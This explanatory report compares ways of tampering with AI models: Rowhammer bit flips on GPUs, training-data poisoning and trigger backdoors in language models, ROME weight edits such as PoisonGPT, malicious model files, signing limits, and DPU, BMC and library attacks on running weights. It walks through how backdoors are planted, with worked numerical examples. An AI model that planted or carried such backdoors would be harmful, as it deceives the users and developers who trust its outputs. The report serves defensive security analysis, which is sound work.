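The Toronto group reported *GPUThor* to Nvidia in April 2026 and, at Nvidia's request, delayed publication until 25 August. Nvidia's new security notice is dated 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised the notice for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now as one of several defences. It also tells customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG adds that ECC isn't a complete defence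 and that a driver update alone won't fully fix the problem.

According to OSG, Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. "Substantially limit" is fair, since turning on the IOMMU on the A6000 would have left the researchers with one usable error out of 27. But that error still gave them root with the IOMMU on, so "block" is too strong. Nvidia's advice is also mostly about protecting the host, so an owner mainly concerned with the model still has to ask who else can run code on the card.

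Monitoring corrected errors should help, since an attacker produces many of them before an uncorrectable one. The Toronto researchers suggest this, but they found that the card's count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. Silent corruption also doesn't trigger the repair mechanism that retires faulty rows. An operator who checks the count once a month might see a moderately high number and not recognize it as a sign of an attack, so an alarm on any sudden increase would be safer.

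Stronger codes can correct several flips at once, but they need more check bits and more memory traffic. The researchers also suggest memory that prevents flips, for instance by counting how often each row is opened. The owner of an A6000 cannot install either of these defenses.

### Data-centre GPUs and attacks outside the laboratory

The largest models usually run on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips. Nobody appears to have flipped bits on one of these cards with Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100. *GPUThor* found none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on any of the newer GDDR6 cards it tested, including the L4 and L40 that many cloud companies use to run models.

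These results are reassuring but don't show that the cards are immune. *GPUThor* tested only one gigabyte on each card, using techniques developed for the older workstation models. The newer cards may have a different built-in defence that needs a different approach, as happened with main memory, where each new defence held until somebody studied it closely. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests showing that HBM isn't physically immune. Chips from an earlier generation flipped after about 20,000 openings, not many more than the A6000 needs. Lin and colleagues also read Nvidia's 2025 notice as suggesting that several generations may be affected, including the data-centre ones.

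Flips might also go unseen on these cards. Recent HBM has a further layer of ECC inside the memory chip, which TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* describes as automatic on Nvidia cards that support it. This layer would correct single flips before a researcher could count them. That makes an attack harder, but when a test finds no flips, researchers can't tell whether the memory resists Rowhammer or the ECC corrected the flips. Researchers have already defeated a similar layer in DDR5 main memory.

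There seems to be no public report of anyone using Rowhammer on a GPU outside research. The *GPUThor* team worked only on their own cards and on rented machines that they controlled, and OSG's notice mentions no victims. A criminal with an account on a shared server would often have easier options, such as a stolen password. But an attack might not be recognised. An operator would probably blame a crash on failing memory, and a single changed weight leaves no entry in any log. The tools are also becoming easier to get. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is public, and The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the *GPUThor* code.

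## Poisoned training data and altered weight files

Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, an attacker who enters through the model doesn't have to run code on the machine that holds the weights. They can plant bad examples in the training data, so that the victim's own training program alters the weights, or edit a finished weight file and get the victim to load it. In both cases the saved file contains the change, so restarting the server won't remove it.

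### How a few examples move the weights

During training, the spam filter turns its score into a probability p that the message is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

It compares p with the label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate email, and then adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight + η × (y − p) × input

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The bias b changes in the same way, with an input of 1.

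Suppose a spammer gets an email with four links, from a stranger, into the training set with the label "legitimate". The filter gives it a score of 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 = 1.6, so p is 0.83, but y is 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ falls by 0.05 × 0.83 × 4, or about 0.17. The table follows the three-link message that the filter used to block:

| Training so far | w₁ | b | Score of the three-link message |
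|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned emails | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| One poisoned email | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| Two poisoned emails | 0.19 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| Two poisoned emails, then one real spam with three links | 0.26 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

Two poisoned emails are enough to get the message delivered, even though the spammer never saw the weights. But the last row shows that correctly labelled spam pushes w₁ back up, so two poisoned emails would hardly matter in a training set with thousands of real spam messages. It therefore seems natural to measure poisoning as a percentage of the data.

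Backdoors largely avoid this resistance. Suppose the filter has a third input, x₃, which is 1 if the message contains a certain nonsense word and 0 otherwise, and the spammer puts that word in every poisoned email. Since x₃ is 0 in all the genuine emails, training on them doesn't change its weight w₃, however many there are. Large networks are more complicated because the trigger shares weights with everything else the model has learned, but the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data.

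### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on language models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

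Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and treated an increase of 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, although the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed. These results don't contradict the theoretical limit of about 9% for a model that must be 90% accurate, because that limit applies to attackers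 who want to raise the overall error, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

An attacker could plausibly place that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share needed to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern.

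Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the instruction and safety training that developers then use to make a chatbot. In a separate experiment with a model of 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that switched the language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. However, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. A backdoor that makes an AI agent do something harmful in a particular situation might also need many more examples than one that produces gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach.

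Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number of examples could put a backdoor in a safety classifier, regardless of the size of the training set. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. Using 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as using 4,000 and 6,000. That comparison alone isn't decisive, since 2,000 poisoned examples might already have been more than enough. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

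### When clean data strengthens the poison

In these studies, clean data at best weakened a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

The main experiment used the language model Qwen3-8B. The researchers told one copy of the model always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. But when they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

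It may seem odd that lists of numbers can teach German at all. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait through data that has nothing visibly to do with it. It requires both models to start from the same weights, so an attacker could use it only against someone fine-tuning a model the attacker also has. But the effect of dilution is more general:

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
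|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma 3 4B | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small classifier of handwritten digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect in the fourth row is the most worrying for safety and also the weakest. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and the figures come from the point in each run where the rate of misaligned answers was highest.

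Longer training doesn't explain the main result. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, they still got no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, since the rate fell back to zero when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

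The spam filter with the nonsense word shows why. Suppose it trains only on poisoned emails that contain four links and the word, all labelled "legitimate", until their score falls from 1.6 to −2. Each update changes w₁ four times as much as w₃, because the inputs are 4 and 1. w₃ ends at only −0.2, so the filter has mostly learned to ignore links and the word has little effect. Now suppose the training data also includes emails with four links but without the word, correctly labelled as spam, and training keeps their score at 2. The two kinds of email differ only in the word, so w₃ has to be −4 for the poisoned ones to score −2, which gives the trigger a much larger effect than it had without the clean emails.

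Clarke and colleagues propose a similar explanation in the form of a regression model. If L is the share of the trait that appears after the trigger, then

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76. The formula gets the shape of the curves right, but it doesn't explain why Gemma learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

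Clarke and colleagues' findings are consistent with the 250-document result. Souly and colleagues' models always had plenty of clean text, and Clarke and colleagues' attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B. Extreme dilution eventually weakened the effect. The findings matter for anyone who checks data in batches, because a company could fine-tune a test model on a supplier's dataset, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with its own. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and data they had built themselves, so how often this would happen by accident is unknown.

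### Editing one fact in a finished model

Someone who has a weight file can edit the weights directly, without training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where language models store facts, they scrambled the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, then restored the intermediate results one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The answer depended heavily on certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

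Meng and colleagues treat the weights of such a layer as a table W that looks things up. Multiplying W by a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, gives another list v, which represents what the model knows about it. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), makes the layer return a new v* for one chosen k*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The term Λ is proportional to the difference between the new answer and the old one. C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and dividing by it keeps the edit from disturbing other facts more than necessary.

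A two-by-two table is enough to show how this works. Let the keys be Space Needle = (1, 0) and Eiffel Tower = (0, 1), and the answers Seattle = (1, 0) and Paris = (0, 1). These keys don't overlap, so C can be left out.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Change | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Edited W | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The first column, the layer's output for the Space Needle, is now Paris. The second column, its output for the Eiffel Tower, is unchanged. "Rank-one" means the whole change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so 2,000 numbers can describe an edit to a table with a million entries.

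ROME made GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, give the new answer to 99.8% of 10,000 test questions, up from 22.2% before editing. The *TFL* attack also made models give chosen wrong answers, using as few as three bit flips. ROME changes far more parameters but can set them to any value, while a Rowhammer attacker can flip bits only in memory cells that happen to be weak.

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security used ROME to show what a dishonest uploader could do. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, according to the AI Incident Database, but it didn't mention the false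 answer. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company publicized the experiment.

Huynh and Hardouin argue that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, because the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so it was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon. Their broader point is still right, since no test can cover every fact. The demonstration also advertised a product that Mithril Security was developing to prove where models come from.

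The regular form of a rank-one edit can leave traces in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how these traces can help identify the edited layer. Anyone who has the original file can find the edit by comparing it with the altered file.

### Changed weights and hidden code

PoisonGPT's weights were edited, but it contained no malware. A model file with harmless weights, or none at all, can still be dangerous if it contains code that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft separates these two problems and treats the second as ordinary malware, with conventional scanners as the first line of defence. Malware scanners cannot detect an edited weight because it is just a number.

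Hidden code, unlike altered weights, attacks the computer that loads the file, and might steal passwords without ever changing the parameters. If it also edits the weights in memory, it does so through the host software. Some files also include a template that arranges a user's messages before the model sees them, and attackers can hide something there too. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded a model with a malicious template to Hugging Face, and the site's security scan raised no warning.

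Code can be hidden in a model file only if the format allows it, and the older pickle format, which does, is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929, or 9.3%. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", apparently in error. Qin and colleagues ran the same scanner on those 21 and on 685 other pickle-based files with no scan result on the site. It flagged 177 of the 706, or a quarter, although all of them were harmless.

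### How often public repositories contain each

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, looked for hidden code by running models in an isolated process and recording what they did to the computer. They checked 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face (about one in 2,600 of the models there). Only two were real malware. The rest were presumably tests and demonstrations, though a small change can turn a harmless-looking test into an attack.

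One of the two cases of real malware gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days. It was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, too small to contain a model. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two cases of real malware.

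These are minimum figures because Ali and Case's tool misses some malicious models. When they also ran several conventional scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and checked the results by hand, they confirmed eight malicious models, of which their tool had caught five. The scanner that Hugging Face uses detected 56% of the original 41.

Openly altered weights are much more common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, between January 2024 and March 2026. People who download these models usually know what they're getting, so they are not victims of tampering. But altering weights has become much easier. A tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new models then rose from about 89 a month to 338.

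There seems to be no count of models with secretly altered weights. Microsoft has built a scanner that gets a model to leak memorised training data and searches that data for likely triggers. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using backdoors it had planted itself. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, identified every poisoned file in their test set, but these were adapters, small add-ons that adjust an existing model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which was tested on whole models, recognised four of five backdoored ones but rated all 17 clean ones "suspicious". With that many false alarms, a survey of Hugging Face would reveal very little about how common altered weights are.

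| What the file contains | Best available count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious code | 146 models among about 329,000 on Hugging Face | Code that never ran during the test |
| Openly altered weights | 11,635 models and copies on Hugging Face | Models without a telling name or description |
| Secretly altered weights | None | No scanner reliable enough for a survey |

### What a signature on a model proves

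A digital signature lets people check that a model is the one its publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard. The publisher computes a hash, a kind of checksum, for every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

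Publishers have to guard their signing keys, because a thief could use a stolen one to sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature also goes into a public log, so a company can notice if an insider signs something in its name. Large publishers have been the first to adopt model signing. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

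A valid signature is evidence about who published the files and whether they have changed since. It says nothing about whether they were any good to begin with:

| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data gave the model a backdoor before the developer signed it | Passes |
| An employee edited the weights before the developer signed them | Passes |
| Somebody altered the file after signing | Fails |
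| A look-alike publisher edited and signed its own copy | Passes for the look-alike's name, fails for the real developer's |
| A bit flipped in memory after the server loaded the file | The check doesn't cover it |

In the first case, the signature protects the backdoor by certifying the poisoned weights as genuine. Something similar happened to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when attackers got into the system that built its products and the company signed and shipped their malware. In the PoisonGPT case, in the fourth row, a user who checked only that the signature was valid and didn't notice the missing "h" would have accepted the model.

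Google (2025) says that signing could prevent most of the model compromises shown in its supply chain diagram. That is plausible for the steps after training, but signing would not have stopped the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A publisher can include the training data in the signed list, which would let an investigator find the bad documents later. But the signature would not prove that the data was clean or that the weights came from it. Sigstore describes trusted records of how a model was trained as a future step.

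### Compared with a memory fault

| | Poisoned data | Altered weight file | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A way to get examples into the training set | Write access to the file, or a victim who downloads the attacker's copy | Code on the machine that holds the weights, and susceptible memory |
| Knowledge of the weights | None for the 250-document attack | All of them for a ROME edit | None to wreck a model, usually all of them to choose its answers |
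| Control | A chosen behaviour, but no chance to test the final model first | A chosen behaviour, tested in advance | Only the bits that this memory can flip |
| Persistence | In every copy of the model, though more training may weaken it | Until somebody replaces the file | Until the server reloads the weights |

Compared with poisoning training data or altering a weight file, memory faults are a poor choice for an attacker who wants a lasting and precise change. Taking over a GPU's page tables makes the change precise, but no more lasting. The main advantage of memory faults is that they work even when the model's developer has vetted the training data and signed the weight file.

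Poisoning requires the least access and knowledge, but it is slow and uncertain. The developer may filter out the poisoned documents or never collect them, and months can pass before the model is in use. Editing a weight file changes the model immediately, but the attacker then has to get somebody to load the file. For a company's private model, that means breaking into the company's storage, while for a public model it might be enough to upload the file under a convincing name.

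Public copies also make an altered file hard to withdraw. 10a Labs found that other users repackaged each uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often in different formats, so removing the original leaves the copies in circulation. The same could happen to a model with a hidden backdoor. Users who discovered the backdoor could go back to the genuine file, but a developer whose training data was poisoned has no clean version of the finished model to restore or to compare the weights with.

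## Changing weights from the server that hosts the model

After a server loads a signed weight file, whether the model can be trusted depends on the machine that runs it. An attacker who controls part of that machine may not need to cause a memory fault, because the operating system, drivers, libraries and some attached devices can write to memory normally. In October 2026, two security companies demonstrated attacks that change a running model's weights this way. Neither attack fits neatly under hardware entry or model entry.

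### Eclypsium's altered forecast

On 29 October, Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for hardware and firmware (the built-in software that controls devices), published a report on tampering with AI servers. Lyngaas (2026) covered the report for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The company's researchers remotely changed the weights of a model on an Nvidia platform. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second scenario, described by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack can take less than a minute, and users do not notice it.

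Kalaycı reports that the attacker first has to control either a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC). A DPU is an extra processor, usually on a network card, that handles network and storage traffic for the CPU. A BMC is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory. Devices like the DPU move data in and out of memory as part of their normal work, so the attacker doesn't need a fault like Rowhammer.

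A BMC runs independently of the server's main operating system, and InfoQ (2026) explains that it can switch the machine on and off, change its hardware configuration and update its firmware. An intruder who controls the BMC might still have access after a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Reloading the weights would correct the false forecast, but the intruder could change the weights again.

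"Remotely" means that the attacker never touches the machine. They still need control of a part of it that ordinary customers can't normally reach, and the minute presumably starts once they have it. How hard that is varies a lot between operators, some of whom leave their BMCs exposed to the internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new BMC flaws in August 2026, and that scans found 86,000 exposed BMCs. Few of these are probably in servers that run large models, and an attacker who can reach a controller can't necessarily take it over.

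Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the files a company has verified and the altered weights in memory. The gap extends to system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. An attacker who rewrote them in memory could also change the chatbot's answers, without altering any parameters.

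The demonstration is better evidence that attackers can reach the weights through the server than it is of the effect of changing them. Researchers had already used rank-one editing to make a model give a chosen false answer. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 gives the size of the change in the forecast, the number of weights involved or the model's performance on other questions, so it is hard to judge whether a routine test would have caught the tampering. Two independent hardware security experts examined the findings at CNN's request and called them credible, which is useful support but weaker than repeating the attack. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but that doesn't mean either agency endorsed the findings.

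The company warns that states could use such methods against particular AI users. A change in one server's memory affects everyone whose requests reach that server and nobody else, so in addition to what the demonstration required, the attacker would have to find out which servers handle the target's requests or alter many servers.

### Would memory protections have stopped it?

Nvidia responded that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block the route, 何 reports. This probably doesn't contradict Eclypsium's findings. Kalaycı lists disabled security settings among the conditions for the attack. He doesn't name them, but if they include the protections Nvidia had in mind, Eclypsium showed what can happen without those protections.

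An IOMMU can block a DPU from memory it shouldn't access. The important practical disagreement is over how often operators enable such protections and configure them correctly. According to the reports on GPU Rowhammer attacks, many machines start with the IOMMU off, so that is a plausible assumption. Eclypsium similarly says that the value of security controls depends on how people configure and use them.

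A BMC complicates Nvidia's reply further because it can change a server's hardware configuration. An attacker who controls one might be able to switch off a protection and restart the machine, so a protection that was on when the attack began could be off when the weights change. This would take longer than a minute, and an operator should notice the unplanned restart. Neither the forecast nor the medical advice shows whether this would work on Nvidia's platform.

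Even correctly configured protections can have flaws. The Hacker News' *hardware security* page describes Mior, an attack made public in November 2026 that can modify the memory of virtual machines that AMD's processors are supposed to shield from the server's operator. It can also fake the signed report of what software the machine runs. Mior requires control of the hypervisor, among other things, so an ordinary customer could not easily use it. Because it targets AMD's technology, it is weak evidence about a DPU on an Nvidia platform, but the claim that protections "effectively block" attacks still needs continued testing.

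Eclypsium and Nvidia both have security products to promote. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that checks firmware against a database of more than 15 million known good versions. The company's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* warns that a backdoor in the BMC of an Nvidia server could control the models running there, and recommends Eclypsium's platform in the next paragraph. Nvidia has announced a new security platform.

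Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Garland (2026) in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, a post on Eclypsium's website. Eclypsium had also joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups, as it announced in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia's involvement makes it less likely that Eclypsium misunderstood the platform. The demonstration would have been more reassuring if it had also shown the same attack failing with the protections on, since that would have tested Nvidia's claim as well as Eclypsium's.

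### A malicious library

The attacker in Eclypsium's case enters below the operating system. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory attack from the same month that started inside the program running the model. Stojaczyk and Tinoco wrote the paper for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring.

Most AI software is written in Python and relies on packages that other people publish. Importing a package runs some of its code, with the same permissions as the program that imports it. Stojaczyk and Tinoco built a small language model that could answer a handful of questions, and loaded it from an ordinary file. They added a malicious package that inserted itself into PyTorch, the library that ran the model. As the program prepared the model to answer questions, the package made a rank-one edit to the weights in GPU memory. The model then gave answers with different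 meanings to the same questions, including one about the moon landing, but the file on disk did not change.

Security software on a server typically watches for programs that open files, start other programs or send data over the network. This edit did none of those things and only ran extra calculations on the GPU, which a model's program uses for calculations all the time. Stojaczyk and Tinoco detect the edit by linking each GPU calculation to the Python code that requested it, and they are also working on detecting the change in the weights.

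Stojaczyk and Tinoco overstate the problem when they write that "there is nothing to scan". The weight file is clean, but an operator who installs only approved versions of packages, and checks them, has a chance of stopping the malicious package before it runs. This doesn't help if the approved version is itself malicious, which does happen. They mention two Python packages compromised in spring 2026, *lightning* and LiteLLM, that ran code to steal passwords and other credentials. Code can also arrive as text and run without being saved as a file.

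Those incidents show that the route is realistic. They are weaker evidence that anyone would use it to edit weights, because attackers can sell credentials more easily and use them against almost any victim. The researchers also made the experiment easier by installing the package themselves and using a model that gives only a handful of answers, so the edits had little else to break. Still, the attack doesn't need weak memory cells, a shared GPU or days of searching. Once the package runs, it can write any value to any weight.

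Both demonstrations alter the weights in memory, but the same defence wouldn't stop both. Confidential computing can put the model inside a protected virtual machine, a form of trusted execution environment. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says this keeps out people with privileged access to the infrastructure, including those who run the host and the hypervisor, but lists vulnerable code inside the protected machine among the threats not covered. The protection should make Eclypsium's attack much harder, since a device outside the machine shouldn't be able to read or rewrite its memory. Stealthium's package would run inside the machine with the weights, and the encryption would hide its activity from outside observers.

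### A hardware fault that trains a backdoor

*FooBaR* showed in 2021 that a hardware fault during training can leave a backdoor in the saved weights. Jakub Breier, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the risk framework that classifies attacks by target and method.

*FooBaR* targets ReLU neurons, a very common type that outputs zero when its input is negative. During training, the attacker disturbs the processor so that a few of these neurons output zero while the model learns from examples of one class. The model learns to associate those zeros with that class. Later, the attacker works out an input that makes the same neurons output zero, and the model assigns it to the chosen class without the attacker having to disturb the processor again.

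The spam filter can show how this works. Suppose it gains a neuron with the output

h = max(0, 1 − x₃)

where x₃ is 1 if the email contains a certain nonsense word and 0 if it doesn't. Real emails never contain the word, so h is always 1 and tells the filter nothing. Now the attacker forces h to 0 while the training program processes some of the legitimate emails. Those emails push the bias b down. They can't push down the weight v that multiplies h, because the size of that adjustment is proportional to h. The remaining emails still have h = 1, so training raises v to keep their scores where they were. Say that b goes from −0.4 to −2.4 and v from 0 to 2, while w₁ stays at 0.5. An email with three links from a stranger now gets these scores:

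| Email | h | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the nonsense word | 1 | 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 − 2.4 = 1.1 | Blocked |
| With the nonsense word | 0 | 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 − 2.4 = −0.9 | Delivered |

Ordinary emails get the same scores as before, so a normal test would find nothing wrong. The effect is much like that of a spammer planting emails containing the word in the training set, but here every email is genuine and correctly labeled. The training program saves the altered weights itself, and the developer signs them.

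In *FooBaR*'s experiments on image classifiers, between 60% and 100% of the crafted inputs worked, with as few as 25 neurons under attack, and the models remained accurate on ordinary images. *FooBaR* only simulated the faults. A real attacker would have to repeatedly cause faults in the right neurons at the right moments during training, and would later need to know the weights leading to those neurons to craft the input. This would be difficult, especially when training runs on thousands of processors. *FooBaR* is still useful for classification because it combines a hardware entry point with the lasting damage of poisoned data. Error-correcting memory wouldn't catch the attack, since the error occurs in the calculation, and reloading the saved model file would restore the backdoor.

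### From a prompt to a memory fault

The hypothetical chatbot attack from the discussion of threat models runs in the opposite direction. The attacker would start as an ordinary user with no account on the server, send a prompt that exploits a bug in a software library, and from there use Rowhammer to cause a fault in the weights.

This chain makes sense only if the bug gives the attacker less than full control of the program that serves the model, such as influence over which memory the library reads. An attacker with full control does not need Rowhammer, because that program can already write to the weights.

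Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose half of the attacker's prompts get past the filters, one in five of those triggers the bug, and one triggered bug in a hundred leads to a damaging bit flip. The chance that a given prompt succeeds is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Better memory could reduce that to almost nothing. But if one triggered bug in ten hands over the serving program, the direct route has a chance of

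0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

which is ten times as high, and better memory does nothing about it. An operator who classified the attack as a memory fault and bought new hardware would have fixed the less likely route. Repairing the library would have closed both.

GPUBreach is a real chain that runs in the opposite order, from a memory fault to the GPU driver.

### Where the classifications disagree

The cases look different depending on which part of the attack the analyst uses to sort them:

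| Case | First foothold | Component exploited | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium | The DPU or the BMC | The attached device's access to the server | Weights of the running model |
| Stealthium | A Python package | The library that runs the model | Weights in GPU memory |
| *FooBaR* | The machine used for training | The processor's calculations | Neuron outputs, and through them the saved weights |
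| Prompt to memory fault | The query interface | A software library, then memory cells | Weights in memory |

The chatbot attack starts with a prompt, so it counts as an attack through the model if analysts classify attacks by the attacker's foothold, but as a hardware attack if they classify by the component that finally changes the weights. *FooBaR* is a hardware attack by either method, though anyone who looked only at the damaged file would group it with data poisoning. Classifying by what the attacker alters separates *FooBaR* from Eclypsium's attack, Stealthium's package and the chatbot attack, which then look nearly the same.

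Eclypsium's case is the hardest to classify. CNN's headline describes it as an attack on hardware, and the DPU and BMC are physical devices. The attacker would reach the weights through the server's memory and buses, which fits the definition of a hardware entry. But the attacker controls these devices through their software, needs no physical fault, and uses abilities that the devices are meant to have. Firmware counts as host software, so the case also fits the definition of a host software entry. Eclypsium's report, quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), describes the running model as depending on a "hierarchy of software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors, and I/O devices". This hierarchy has no obvious boundary between software and hardware.

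### A third category, or the whole chain?

A third category for host software would cover Stealthium's package and an administrator's edits to weights in memory. Geller reports that the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, is the easiest target. If so, a classification that leaves it out is not much use to a defender.

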